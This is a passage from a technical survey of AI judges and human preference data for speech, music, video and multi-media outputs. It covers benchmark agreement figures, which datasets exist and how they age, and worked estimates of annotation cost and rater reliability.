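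Older models built specifically to predict speech quality did better on material like their training data. One of them, MOSANET+, scored 85.0 percent on the English voices but only 62.5 percent on Thai, slightly below the 64.0 percent that GPT-4o-Audio scored with joined clips and examples.

The same general models look much better when they rank whole systems. Manakul and colleagues compared the models' rankings with human ones using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. GPT-4o-Audio reached 0.93 on spoken versions of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.91 on SpeakBench, which has 82 spoken instructions and 13 speech systems. For that result, it judged each pair three times, on content, delivery and sound quality, and the majority decided. However, Chandra and colleagues found that the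 same model's individual verdicts from audio on SpeakBench matched human ones only about half the time.

Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose people prefer system A's reply to system B's on 70 percent of prompts, and a judge agrees with them on 60 percent of pairs, whichever system is better. The judge then prefers A on

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54

of the prompts. Over 1,000 prompts A wins about 540 comparisons, and the chance that B comes out ahead is under one percent. The ranking is right even though the judge was wrong about 400 pairs. With 100 prompts, A would come out ahead only about three times in four. The judge also makes the systems look much closer than they are, since A's share of wins falls from 70 to 54 percent.

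This works only if the errors do not favour one system. Suppose B's voice is louder and the judge tends to score louder voices higher. It might then be right on 95 percent of the prompts where B is better but only 45 percent of those where A is better. Its overall accuracy is still 60 percent (0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.95), but it picks A on only 33 percent of prompts, although A is better on 70 percent. Testing on more prompts would make this wrong ranking more certain.

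Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio prefers longer replies. Among pairs that people had rated as ties, it chose the longer reply 49.3 percent of the time and the shorter one 37.9 percent. They argue that this did not change the ranking of systems because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular system benefited. A developer whose new model gives longer replies than the old one could not assume that the bias favors neither. Averaging across prompts does not help best-of-N selection, which depends on the judge's verdict on the few outputs for each prompt.

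The 0.93 figure is also weaker evidence about speech than it seems, because the Chatbot Arena voters read the replies, and Manakul and colleagues added the voices later. It shows that a judge can follow the content from audio. The SpeakBench figure is better evidence about spoken replies as such, although 13 systems is a small sample for a correlation.

### Spoken dialogue

*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on whole conversations with a benchmark called ESDR-Bench. It has 1,726 pairs, and how each pair was made determines which version counts as better. In 1,476 pairs, a recording of real people always counts as better than a synthetic version of the same words. In the other 250, both versions are synthetic, and a script in conversational style counts as better than one in written style.

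General models judged differences in style more accurately than differences in voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.8 percent on style but 72.6 percent on comparisons of human and synthetic speech. GPT-4o Audio scored 98.0 percent on style and 51.1 percent on voice, which is close to guessing. Lu and colleagues' own seven-billion-parameter reward model, SDiaReward, scored 96.7 percent overall, compared with 76.4 percent for Gemini.

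That score is suspiciously high. When three people rated each of 75 pairs without seeing the labels, their ratings matched the labels 83.5 percent of the time. On the 20 pairs drawn at random, agreement was 76.7 percent, though an estimate from so few pairs could easily be off by ten points or more. A judge that matches the labels more often than people do has probably learned to recognise synthetic speech, which people do not always notice or mind.

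Lu and colleagues dispute this reading. They tested SDiaReward on speech from three synthesisers absent from its training data, and it still picked the human voice 90.9 to 98.3 percent of the time. A dedicated detector of fake audio scored only 38.6 percent on one of them. SDiaReward is therefore unlikely to rely on the quirks of a single synthesiser. But every pair compared a human voice with a synthetic one, so the results cannot show whether the model would rank two synthetic voices as listeners do, which is what most developers need. SpeechJudge-Eval, which is based on human comparisons of synthetic speech, comes closer to testing that ability.

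ESDR-Bench is also only partly public. To limit copyright and privacy risks, Lu and colleagues release the labels, the splits and the evaluation code but no raw audio. Anyone running the test has to get the recordings from two existing datasets and from YouTube, where videos can disappear.

### Music

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests judges of music against human preferences. It contains 4,027 pairs of generated pieces from 23 models and commercial services. For each pair, 31 annotators chose the better piece separately for musicality and for how well it followed the request, and noted how confident they were. A request can combine a description, lyrics and a reference recording, as many music generators now allow.

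Ma and colleagues set aside 500 pairs from the dataset, CMI-Pref, for testing, divided equally among four kinds of request. The full benchmark also includes 1,340 votes from Music Arena, a website for comparing music generators, and two older sets with 913 clips in all. Each clip in the older sets has a mean opinion score, the average of several listeners' ratings, so the benchmark can also test pointwise judges.

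Ma and colleagues' own small reward model, CMI-RM, agreed with the annotators on musicality in 78.2 percent of the 500 test pairs. A general audio-quality predictor from the Audiobox project reached 73.8 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.0 percent. The newer Gemini 3 Pro reached only 65.8 percent, but it followed the mean opinion scores more closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is not clearly the worse judge of music. For requests that included a reference recording, CMI-RM correctly picked the piece that better followed the request in up to 79.2 percent of pairs, compared with 72.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

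People disagree about music too. When three annotators relabelled the test pairs, they matched the original labels 75.2 percent of the time on musicality and 75.0 percent on following the request. CMI-RM's 78.2 percent does not show that it judges music better than a person, because a three-point difference on 500 pairs could be chance, and because the model trained on thousands of other labels from the same project and may have learned those annotators' tastes. A score in the high seventies is probably near the most that this test can measure. Each of the four kinds of request has only 125 pairs, so its score is uncertain by about eight points either way.

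The Music Arena votes help check whether the result holds for other listeners. On those votes, CMI-RM scored 73.4 percent and SongEval, an older model trained on ratings of full-length songs, scored 73.9 percent. A developer who only needs to judge how good a song sounds, not how well it matches a request, could therefore start with either model. Ma and colleagues also had people compare real recordings with pieces that CMI-RM had selected from several attempts, and people consistently preferred the real recordings.

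### Several media in one benchmark

Scores from separate benchmarks do not show which medium is hardest to judge, because their pairs and filters differ. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) used one procedure for four media. Its benchmark has 893 requests that call for text, images, audio, video, documents or a mixture, each with written criteria for every expected output. One request asks for a crochet video, still pictures of the patterns and the pronunciation of "crochet".

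The benchmark mainly tests whether models return the right kinds of output, which they seldom do. To test the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, audio and video. The judge graded the results against the criteria, and human annotators marked each output as correct or not without seeing the criteria. The judge passed an output only if it met all of its criteria.

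| Medium | Outputs compared | Agreement (%) | Agreement expected by chance (%) | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9 | 56 | 0.34 |
| Image | 415 | 66.5 | 53 | 0.28 |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6 | 52 | 0.45 |
| Video | 281 | 74.4 | 63 | 0.31 |

Scott's pi corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above the chance level by the maximum possible agreement above that level, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The chance figures in the table can be calculated from the other two columns. Video has the highest raw agreement, but the judge and the annotators both gave one verdict much more often than the other, so they would often have agreed by chance. After the correction, audio ranks first and video ranks below text.

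The result for audio seems to conflict with the weak performance of speech judges elsewhere. One likely reason is that the criteria can cover things that are easy to check, such as whether a recording pronounces a word correctly, while judges on SpeakBench must decide which delivery is better. All the audio also came from a single speech synthesiser. Google made the synthesiser, the image and video generators, and the judge, and Patel and colleagues warn that the judge may favour outputs from its own model family. In a small sample of disagreements, most of the outputs that the judge passed and people rejected were edits that were unfaithful to the original picture or video.

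Jin and colleagues' *Omni-Reward* introduces Omni-RewardBench, which covers nine tasks in text, images, video, audio and 3D. Chan and colleagues presented a different benchmark with the same name at the ACL conference in 2026, so a published "Omni-RewardBench" score is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark was used.

### Gaps at the end of 2026

Developers can now test judges of video, speech and music on public data, so the complaint that Ko and colleagues made in 2025 applies less to these media too. Music has the best data on human preference, because annotators chose the winners and relabelled the test set. There are enough pairs of answers about video to test whether judges detect factual errors, but not to measure taste. For speech, SpeakBench is large enough to rank systems but too small for much else.

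Public benchmarks remain weak at testing sound and picture together. The Modality Maturity Index grades each medium separately, and Patel and colleagues explicitly leave out whether generated audio and video match. Islam and Song exclude questions about music and tone of voice. A judge could score well on both benchmarks and still fail to detect that a speaker's lips don't match the words.

For 3D, developers can at least start with Omni-RewardBench, by Jin and colleagues. Language coverage is uneven. The Modality Maturity Index is entirely in English, while AudioJudge includes Mandarin and Thai. On the Thai pairs, the best of AudioJudge's prompting methods scored 69.5 percent and human listeners 77.5 percent, and the specialised models did worse than either. These pairs give developers a small test of pronunciation, but they cannot show whether a judge recognises a warm or natural reply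 in Thai.

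## Which preference data are public in each modality

A team that trains its own judge needs preference pairs separate from its test pairs. In January 2025 the public data was mostly text, with "limited image and scarce video examples", according to Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*. They had GPT-4o label part of the data they lacked. By December 2026 the shortage had become very uneven across modalities. Developers of image judges can download more than a million human choices between generated pictures, while a 2026 set of human choices between generated videos with sound has only about 10,000 pairs, and no download has been announced.

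### The main datasets

Generated images have by far the most human data. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPDv2, with 798,000 choices, and lists two older sets, ImageReward with 137,000 and Pick-a-Pic with 584,000. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) released HPDv3, with 1.17 million. For written answers about images and video, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides 120,000 pairs, drawn from answers that more than 50 annotators ranked over two months. An earlier human-labelled set, LLaVA-RLHF, has 10,000 examples, according to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025).

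Liu, Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 comparisons of generated videos to train a judge called VideoReward (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, 2025). Tong, Wang and colleagues published 5,421 video comparisons (*MJ-VIDEO*, 2025). For speech, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues gathered expert ratings at Meta (*GSRM*, 2026), and Li, Hu and colleagues describe an internal judge called VoiceJudge (*M5-TTS*, 2026).

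Two projects cover video with sound. In *EmoPrefer*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two written descriptions better captured a speaker's emotions. *MER 2026* (2026), the paper for an emotion recognition competition, gives the sizes of the EmoPrefer dataset and a larger second version. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two generated clips. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed size.

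| Medium | Dataset | Pairs | Labelled by | What was judged | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | UltraFeedback, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and others | about 1 million in one set | people or models | written answers | yes |
| Image understanding | LLaVA-RLHF | 10,000 | people | answers about images | yes |
| | VLFeedback | – | a model | answers about images | yes |
| | RLAIF-V | – | models | answers about images | yes |
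| | MM-RLHF | 120,000 | people | answers about images and video, safety | yes |
| Image generation | ImageReward | 137,000 | people | pictures for a prompt | yes |
| | Pick-a-Pic | 584,000 | users of a web application | pictures for a prompt | yes |
| | HPDv2 | 798,000 | people | pictures for a prompt | yes |
| | HPDv3 | 1,170,000 | people | pictures for a prompt | yes |
| Video generation | VideoReward | 182,000 | people | picture, motion, match to prompt | apparently not |
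| | MJ-Video | 5,421 | people | five aspects, including safety | yes |
| Speech | SpeechJudge-Data | 99,000 | people | naturalness | yes |
| | GSRM | none (31,000 ratings) | people | naturalness of single recordings | not known to be public |
| | VoiceJudge | about 100,000 | people | naturalness, expressiveness | no |
| Music | CMI-Pref | 4,027 | people | musicality, match to request | yes |
| Video with sound, understanding | EmoPrefer-Data | 574 | people | descriptions of emotion | yes, non-commercial |
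| | EmoPrefer-Data-V2 | 2,096 | one person per pair | descriptions of emotion | through MER 2026 |
| Video with sound, generation | VAPref-10K | about 10,300 | people | whole clips | none announced |
| 3D | Omni-RewardBench | test set only | people | generated objects | yes |

### Why the totals mislead

One human decision can produce several preference pairs. For the training part of HPDv2, one annotator ranked each set of four pictures. A ranking of four contains six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 comparisons, and an annotator who misread a prompt could get all six wrong. In the test part, ten annotators each judged the same 15,300 pairs, adding 153,000 comparisons. The 798,000 choices therefore cover about 660,000 different pairs, nearly all judged by only one person.

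HPDv3 is more reliable than HPDv2. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in most of the dataset, and Ma, Shui and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for HPDv2. But part of HPDv3 comes from users of the image generator Midjourney, who picked one picture out of four. Each choice yields three pairs, all based on one person's judgment. HPDv3 also extends HPDv2, so adding their totals would probably count some material twice.

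The size of a preference dataset depends on the unit counted. MJ-Video's annotators made 72 separate judgements about each pair of videos, so its size could be given as 5,421 pairs or 390,000 annotations. Sources can also disagree about the size of a well-known dataset. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* gives 1,400 examples for RLHF-V, a collection of human corrections to answers about images, while *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) gives 5,700, probably because the set grew after its first release.

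Many of the preference labels for answers about images came from models. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) classes VLFeedback, whose answers came from a pool of 12 models including GPT-4V and LLaVA 1.5, as synthetic. A judge trained on such labels can learn the labelling model's mistakes as well as its preferences. Human-labelled sets can also contain artificial answers. When all the answers to a question were poor, the MM-RLHF annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were good, they added errors to some. This avoided ties, but deliberate errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make.

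Most datasets also cover a single task. Choices between images generated from a prompt are little help in judging whether an edit left the background unchanged. MM-RLHF is broader than most, but only 4,235 of its roughly 30,000 questions concern video. Three models answered each of those, giving three pairs per question and about 12,700 video pairs, roughly a tenth of the dataset's total.

The most serious problem is that a judge may be able to predict the labels without looking at the material. Every pair in EmoPrefer compares descriptions from two different generators. In *Style over Substance*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a simple statistical model on the second version of the dataset, using only each description's length and its generator's name. It scored 65.8 on a weighted accuracy measure, compared with 66.8 for seven-billion-parameter judges trained on the same task with access to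 the text or the recordings.

The shortcut works because people preferred the description from the generator with the better overall record in 66 percent of the pairs. In the other pairs, the trained judges still favored that generator's style 63 to 80 percent of the time. Training on more pairs of the same kind would probably strengthen this bias. VideoReward's training pairs also compare videos from two different generators, so it could have learned the same shortcut, although nobody has shown that it relies on it.

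### How preference data age

A preference dataset records what people chose among the outputs available at the time. The newest image generator in HPDv2 is Stable Diffusion 2.0, from 2022. HPDv3 adds later ones, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, but these date from 2024. The 12 video generators used for VideoReward were released between June 2023 and September 2024. The newest is Kling 1.5, whereas Huang and colleagues were already testing on Kling 2.6.

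Liu and colleagues built their video preference set because they thought earlier sets were outdated. Older clips were short, blurry and full of glitches. A judge trained on them may penalize flicker that current generators no longer produce and overlook fine detail or movement that develops over several seconds.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *UVE*. They tested VideoScore, a judge trained on ratings of videos from February 2024 and earlier. The test clips came from eight generators released between June and December 2024. VideoScore did worse than random scoring on seven of the eight aspects it could assess. On technical quality, which covers noise, blur and distortion, it scored 30.4 percent, compared with 47.6 percent for random scoring.

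Age may not explain all of this. When people found two videos equally good or equally bad, the test checks the judge's scores against fixed thresholds, so a judge that uses the scale differently loses points even if it orders videos correctly. Still, DOVER, a small model built for video quality, scored 69.2 percent on the same aspect, so the task was feasible. The pattern is similar for images, where ImageReward, from 2023, does barely better than guessing on pairs from recent generators.

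Labels for how well a video follows its prompt stay useful longer than labels for appearance and motion. When Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on an older benchmark, they used only its prompt-following score, because the old clips looked and moved too differently from the model's training data. That score agreed with human preferences on 72.9 percent of pairs, excluding ties, about as often as on modern videos. People in 2026 judge whether a video contains the red bicycle in the prompt much as they did in 2023, but they expect more natural motion. A team with an old dataset could keep its prompt-following labels and spend its budget on new labels for appearance and motion.

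### Opinion scores and pairs

Speech researchers have collected human judgements for decades, mostly as mean opinion scores for single clips. GSRM continues that practice. Experts listened to synthetic conversations of about 50 seconds and rated each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as intonation and pacing, and on how human it sounded overall. An average of 6.8 people rated each recording, so GSRM's 31,000 ratings would cover only about 4,600 recordings, which matches the size of its training set. All the recordings came from Meta's own systems.

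A developer can turn such scores into pairs by picking the clip with the higher average as the winner. This works best when both clips answer the same request and the averages are reliable, which isn't guaranteed. Shen and colleagues split the raters of each recording into two random groups and found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' averages. With between three and four raters in a group, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two individual raters. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two clips is therefore a weak label, and equal averages give no label.

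Liu and colleagues could compare the two formats directly because the same annotators had scored each video from 1 to 5 and also chosen between videos. They trained one version of their judge on the scores and another on the choices, then tested both on new pairs. Excluding ties, the version trained on choices was right 72.6 percent of the time and the version trained on scores 70.2 percent. Almost all of the difference came from how the videos looked and moved. Training on choices instead of scores raised accuracy on motion from 65.6 to 73.5 percent, but accuracy on matching the prompt only from 71.0 to 71.6 percent. They explain that people can often see which of two videos is better even after giving both the same score. On the older benchmark the two versions did equally well, so single scores are a usable substitute where pairs do not exist.

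The same imbalance affects video. Of ten earlier datasets that Wang, Liu and colleagues compare, seven have only ratings of single videos.

### Collecting preferences for video with sound

VA-Judger is the most complete recent example of filling a gap in preference data with new human labels. Developers had been training models that generate video with sound on a mix of automatic scores for picture quality, sound quality and synchronisation. Huang and colleagues argue that a clip can score well on these and still fail as a whole, for example when well-timed sound accompanies the wrong event. They wanted labels from people who had watched and heard the entire clip.

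The prompts are based on 10,173 real clips from YouTube, Bilibili, films and television series. One model described each clip, and another rewrote the description as a prompt. Filtering left about 9,000 prompts, which three open generators used to make new clips.

Some of the resulting pairs were easy because they compared clips from a clearly better generator and a weaker one. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80 percent of a trial set of 200 easy pairs, and Huang and colleagues used its judgements for all 4,390. The hard pairs contained two clips made by the same generator from the same prompt, with different random seeds. Gemini agreed with people on only 60 percent of 200 hard pairs, so human annotators labelled all 9,146. They chose the better clip and marked which of five qualities had decided it: match to the prompt, agreement between sound and picture, sound quality, picture quality,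 or completeness. The hard pairs also rule out the shortcut that Li and Wang found, since neither clip comes from a better-known generator.

The judge started from Qwen3-Omni, an open omni-modal model, and first learned to imitate Gemini's written judgements of the easy pairs. Gemini also wrote judgements of the hard pairs, but Huang and colleagues kept only those that chose the same clip as the annotator and scored it higher on every quality the annotator had marked. Fewer than half, 4,436, passed. Reinforcement learning then used almost all the hard pairs, with the reward

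R = ½ × (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the marked qualities on which the preferred clip scores higher).

Suppose an annotator preferred a clip for its sound and picture quality. A judge that picks the same clip but rates only its sound higher scores ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and one that picks it for entirely different reasons scores 0.5.

On 1,150 separate test pairs, VA-Judger agreed with people 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent for Qwen3-Omni before training. Its accuracy was 76.3 percent on easy pairs, 66.0 percent on hard ones and 63.4 percent on clips from five commercial generators that it had not seen in training. According to the paper's appendix, CLAP, an existing automatic score for how well a sound matches a text, reached 66.2 percent on the same commercial clips. This weakens the evidence that VA-Judger works well on clips from new generators,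 although CLAP was close to chance on the other pairs and so is not the better judge overall. Huang and colleagues do not report how often two annotators agreed, which makes it hard to say how much room for improvement is left.

The judge worked well as a reward. Huang and colleagues used it to train the generator LTX-2, and 20 people then compared three versions of the generator on 200 prompts. They chose the version trained with the judge 62.3 percent of the time, a version trained on separate automatic scores 27.6 percent, and the original 10.1 percent.

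However, synchronisation seems to have suffered. On an automatic measure of timing errors, where lower is better, the original scored 0.430, the version trained on automatic scores 0.226 and the new version 0.592. Huang and colleagues point out that the version trained on automatic scores had been rewarded for doing well on this measure. That explains its low score, but not why the new version did worse than the original. The human comparison also omitted a version trained with the untuned Qwen3-Omni as judge, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the 9,146 human labels.

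### Data that stay private

Some of the largest human preference datasets are not public, even though the judges trained on them have been released or are due to be. Liu and colleagues host the VideoReward model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but the 182,000 comparisons used to train it do not appear to be available. VoiceJudge was trained on about 100,000 human-labelled pairs. Li, Hu and colleagues plan to release its weights and the code to run it, but they do not mention releasing the pairs.

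Developers can use a released judge model to score outputs, but without its preference data, outsiders cannot retrain it on a newer base model, remove outdated comparisons or check the labels for shortcuts the judge could have learned. This matters for VoiceJudge because its makers also use its judgments as evidence for their own speech synthesiser. VoiceJudge rated that synthesiser above a rival in 84.9 percent of 311 comparisons with the outputs in one order and 86.5 percent with the order reversed. The similarity of the two rates is evidence against strong position bias, but other biases are difficult to test for without the labels.

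### Where the shortage remains

Preference data for generated images is no longer scarce, but developers lack comparisons between the latest generators. For written answers about images, MM-RLHF alone offers 120,000 human-labelled pairs, and developers can add model-labelled pairs from VLFeedback, RLAIF-V or ready-made collections such as CodeGoat24 (2025), *UnifiedReward Training Data*. Far more human-labelled data exists for text, so the *MSRL* paper's complaint of scarcity in March 2026 was fair relative to text, but it exaggerated the shortage.

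Public preference data for speech has changed the most. SpeechJudge-Data contains 99,000 human comparisons, so it is hard to claim that models that judge how natural speech sounds lack public training data. The set does not meet the need for data on spoken conversation, where the tone has to suit what the other person said. For generated video, access to the data and its age are bigger problems than the amount of labelling, because the largest human set in the table appears to be private and its newest clips date from 2024.

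The claim still holds for music, where CMI-Pref leaves about 3,500 pairs for training, and for video with sound. It also holds for most of the less common media that Ko and colleagues named in 2025. None of the training sets in the table covers 3D objects, thermal images or molecules. Omni-RewardData, a training set for judges of several media, could be a starting point for transfer to these, but a developer of a 3D judge will probably need to collect at least some new human comparisons.

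## What human preference labels cost, and how many are needed

When no public dataset fits, a developer has to pay people to compare outputs. The price of one usable preference pair is

cost per pair = (raters per pair × hours per comparison × hourly wage) / share of pairs kept.

Suppose three people each spend two minutes comparing a pair of outputs and earn $15 an hour. Labeling the pair then costs 3 × 2/60 × $15 = $1.50. If the developer drops half of the pairs because the raters disagreed, each remaining pair has cost $3. The real cost is higher, because this calculation leaves out platform fees, rater training and generating the outputs.

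### Readers and listeners on the same replies

The time per comparison and the number of raters both depend on the medium. Broukhim and colleagues measured both for text and speech under matched conditions. They took 100 exchanges, each with two candidate replies, from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. A quarter of these came from the 10% of exchanges whose two replies differed most in length. They converted all 200 replies to speech with Kokoro, an open speech synthesiser, using the same neutral voice.

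The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, at $12 an hour. They randomly assigned half to read the replies and half to listen to them. Both groups saw the earlier conversation as text. Each person judged 20 pairs, scoring both replies from 1 to 100 on a slider without visible numbers and then choosing the better reply or a tie. Everyone also judged an extra pair at the start, with one sensible reply and one nonsensical one, and the researchers excluded the 12 people who preferred the nonsense. That left about nine ratings of each reply in each medium.

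Listeners took an average of 136 seconds per pair, and readers took 79. Both groups found the task about equally difficult, so listeners probably spent most of the extra time waiting for the clips to play. Listeners also had to rate the sound quality, and would have been slightly faster without that step. Both groups got faster with practice, and their ratings stayed stable. Readers sped up more because listeners cannot skim.

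At $12 an hour, a 136-second audio judgement costs $0.45 and a text judgement costs $0.26. With nine raters, the cost is $4.08 per audio pair and $2.37 per text pair. Paying the 13 percent of listeners who failed the nonsense check would raise the cost per audio pair to about $4.70.

### What each extra rater adds

One person's score is unreliable, which is the reason to hire nine. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. It is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if the raters agree on the score for every reply. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, a difference that could be due to chance. By a common convention, 0.5 counts as moderate and 0.75 as good.

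The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k raters from the reliability of one:

R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1)).

For audio, R(1) is 0.312 before rounding, so three raters give 0.936 / 1.624 = 0.58 and nine give 2.808 / 3.496 = 0.80. The table applies the formula to both media, with costs at $12 an hour.

| Raters per pair | Reliability, audio | Cost, audio | Reliability, text | Cost, text |
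|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | $0.45 | 0.24 | $0.26 |
| 3 | 0.58 | $1.36 | 0.49 | $0.79 |
| 9 | 0.80 | $4.08 | 0.74 | $2.37 |
| 20 | 0.90 | $9.07 | 0.86 | $5.27 |

Adding a second and third rater raises the reliability of an audio score by 0.27 and costs about $0.90. Going from 9 to 20 raters raises it by 0.10 and costs about $5.

These figures describe how reliably raters score one reply among all 200, which is easier than picking the better of two replies to the same prompt. Some prompts got two good replies and others two poor ones, and raters can agree on that without agreeing on which reply is better. For 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues randomly split each group of raters in half and compared the winners each half chose. The halves chose the same winner for only 56 percent of prompts for audio and 54 percent for text. With so few prompts, the true figures could be more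 than ten points higher or lower, but nine raters may still be too few to tell which reply is better when the two are close in quality.

The paper gives a more optimistic estimate, suggesting that two or three raters per pair are often enough. In its resampling analysis, a single listener picked the same winner as the full panel on 60 percent of prompts. This is no evidence that a single listener is informative, because each listener's own scores count toward the panel's average. If nine people gave random scores, any one of them would still pick the same winner as the panel about 61 percent of the time.

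The match was better, at 76 percent, on the fifth of prompts where an AI model's scores for the two replies differed most. Broukhim and colleagues therefore propose having a model score both replies first, then hiring two raters instead of three when the scores are more than nine points apart. This saves a third of the cost on those prompts, but only a fifth of prompts qualify, so the overall saving is about 7 percent.

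### Why labels for text do not carry over to speech

Developers of speech systems often have a synthesiser read aloud the replies in text datasets. Reusing the text preference labels would avoid paying new raters, but it assumes that listeners and readers prefer the same replies. In this study, the two groups agreed on only 53 of 100 prompts.

That number is weak evidence of a difference between media, because two halves of the same group agreed only slightly more often. A statistical model of the individual scores gives stronger evidence, since it fitted the data clearly better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt. Changing the medium shifted the gap between the two replies' scores by an amount that varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of 13 points on the 100-point scale. The shifts had no clear overall direction, so a developer cannot convert text labels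 into speech labels with a single correction.

The largest disagreements between readers and listeners suggest some causes. One user asked for an interesting fact about fish, and one reply gave three facts while the other gave one. Readers preferred the longer reply by an average of 82 to 48. Listeners preferred the shorter one by 91 to 58, and one complained that the user had asked for a single fact. In another pair, one reply about what to watch ended with an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers could skip the extra lines and scored the two replies almost equally, but listeners had to hear them and gave that reply 34 points and the other 75.

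Context also seems to matter. The two groups picked different winners 68 percent of the time on the forty prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, compared with 35 percent on self-contained prompts.

The rule for turning scores into labels also needs adjusting. The median gap between the two scores was 20 points when listeners declared a winner and 34 when readers did. Treating every gap of 20 points or less as a tie would discard about half of the listeners' stated preferences but a smaller share of the readers'.

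The study's results apply only to text read aloud, because language models wrote the replies for reading and a synthetic voice spoke them. Replies written for speech would probably be shorter, and a natural voice can hesitate or convey emotion. The flat voice may explain part of the difference between listeners and readers. In a follow-up with Chatterbox, a more expressive synthesiser, the score gap at which listeners declared a winner moved about 61 percent of the way towards the readers' gap. All the participants also lived in the United States, and most were native English speakers.

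A developer can reuse the prompts and replies from a text dataset, but should pay listeners for new labels. The safest text labels to keep are those that reflect a strong preference, because readers and listeners agreed more often when both groups had a clear favourite.

### What other projects paid

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SpeechJudge* that their 99,000 labelled speech pairs have a market value of about $70,000, or $0.71 per pair. Two people judged each pair, and a third judged it only if the first two disagreed, for an average of 2.49 judgements per pair. This costs 17 percent less than hiring three people for every pair.

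For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between 10 seconds and five minutes. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost was higher.

The other two projects in the table are benchmarks. For PLAYLISTEVAL, Islam and Song paid an average of $8.23 an hour for 87 hours of work checking 152 pairs of answers about video. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues paid professional image raters $85 an hour. The costs in that row are only illustrative because they are based on an assumed two minutes per comparison. A dash marks an unknown figure.

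| Project | Medium | Raters per pair | Hourly wage | Cost per judgement | Cost per rated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | text | – | – | – | $0.10–0.70 |
| Same Words, Different Judgments | text | 9 | $12 | $0.26 | $2.37 |
| SpeechJudge | speech | 2.49 | – | $0.28 | $0.71 |
| Same Words, Different Judgments | speech | 9 | $12 | $0.45 | $4.08 |
| PLAYLISTEVAL | answers about video | 3 | $8.23 | $1.57 | $4.71 |
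| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | generated images | 3 | $85 | $2.83 (assumed time) | $8.50 (assumed time) |

Much of the variation in cost per pair comes from differences in how many raters judge each pair. A speech pair in SpeechJudge cost about a sixth as much to label as one in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, but each individual judgement cost more than half as much as in that study.

Raters' wages differ by a factor of ten. Islam and Song hired experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, while Hu and colleagues used a specialist annotation company. Higher pay may lead to closer attention or better judgement, but none of these projects compared low-paid and high-paid raters on the same pairs.

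Tools can partly replace an annotator's expertise when an answer contains facts that can be checked. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 could use search engines and language models, and models checked many factual answers in advance. These tools are less useful for judging whether a voice sounds warm or a picture looks good.

The length of the material limits how quickly raters can judge it. In PLAYLISTEVAL, raters took about 11 minutes per judgement on average, even though a model had picked out the relevant moments and the interface marked the differences between the two answers. Each question draws on two video segments of up to half an hour. Watching both in full would have taken each rater about an hour and raised the cost to about $25 per pair.

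A longer questionnaire also takes more time. For MJ-Video, Tong and colleagues collected 72 annotations for every pair of generated videos. Annotators rated each video on 28 detailed criteria, such as distorted faces, flicker and objects that vanish, and on five broader aspects, for a total of 66 ratings per pair. They then chose the better video on each of the five aspects and overall, which added six annotations. If each annotation took five seconds, a pair would take six minutes and cost $1.20 at $12 an hour, several times the price of a quick overall choice. The detailed ratings let a developer see why one video won and train a judge to score motion separately from safety.

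Discarding pairs raises the cost of each pair kept. Hu and colleagues kept about 3,000 of the 5,900 pairs their raters compared, so an assumed $8.50 per rated pair becomes about $16.70 per usable pair. In SpeechJudge, all the raters agreed on 51.5 percent of pairs. A developer who kept only those would pay $1.37 per pair instead of $0.71, and more if they also removed ties.

Discarding pairs before anyone labels them is much cheaper. Tong and colleagues started with 42,809 pairs of videos and kept 5,421. GPT-4 removed videos unrelated to their prompts, and three models then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on the five aspects. The researchers dropped a pair if at least one video scored below 5 on every aspect, or if both videos had identical scores throughout. Finally, people checked for very poor or nearly identical videos. Only the remaining pairs went through the 72 annotations. The filtering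 models may remove pairs that people would have found informative.

Labelling also takes time. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on Skywork-Reward-V2 for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that pace, labelling 99,000 pairs once would take eight months to a year. SpeechJudge's 69 annotators finished in two months.

### How large a test set has to be

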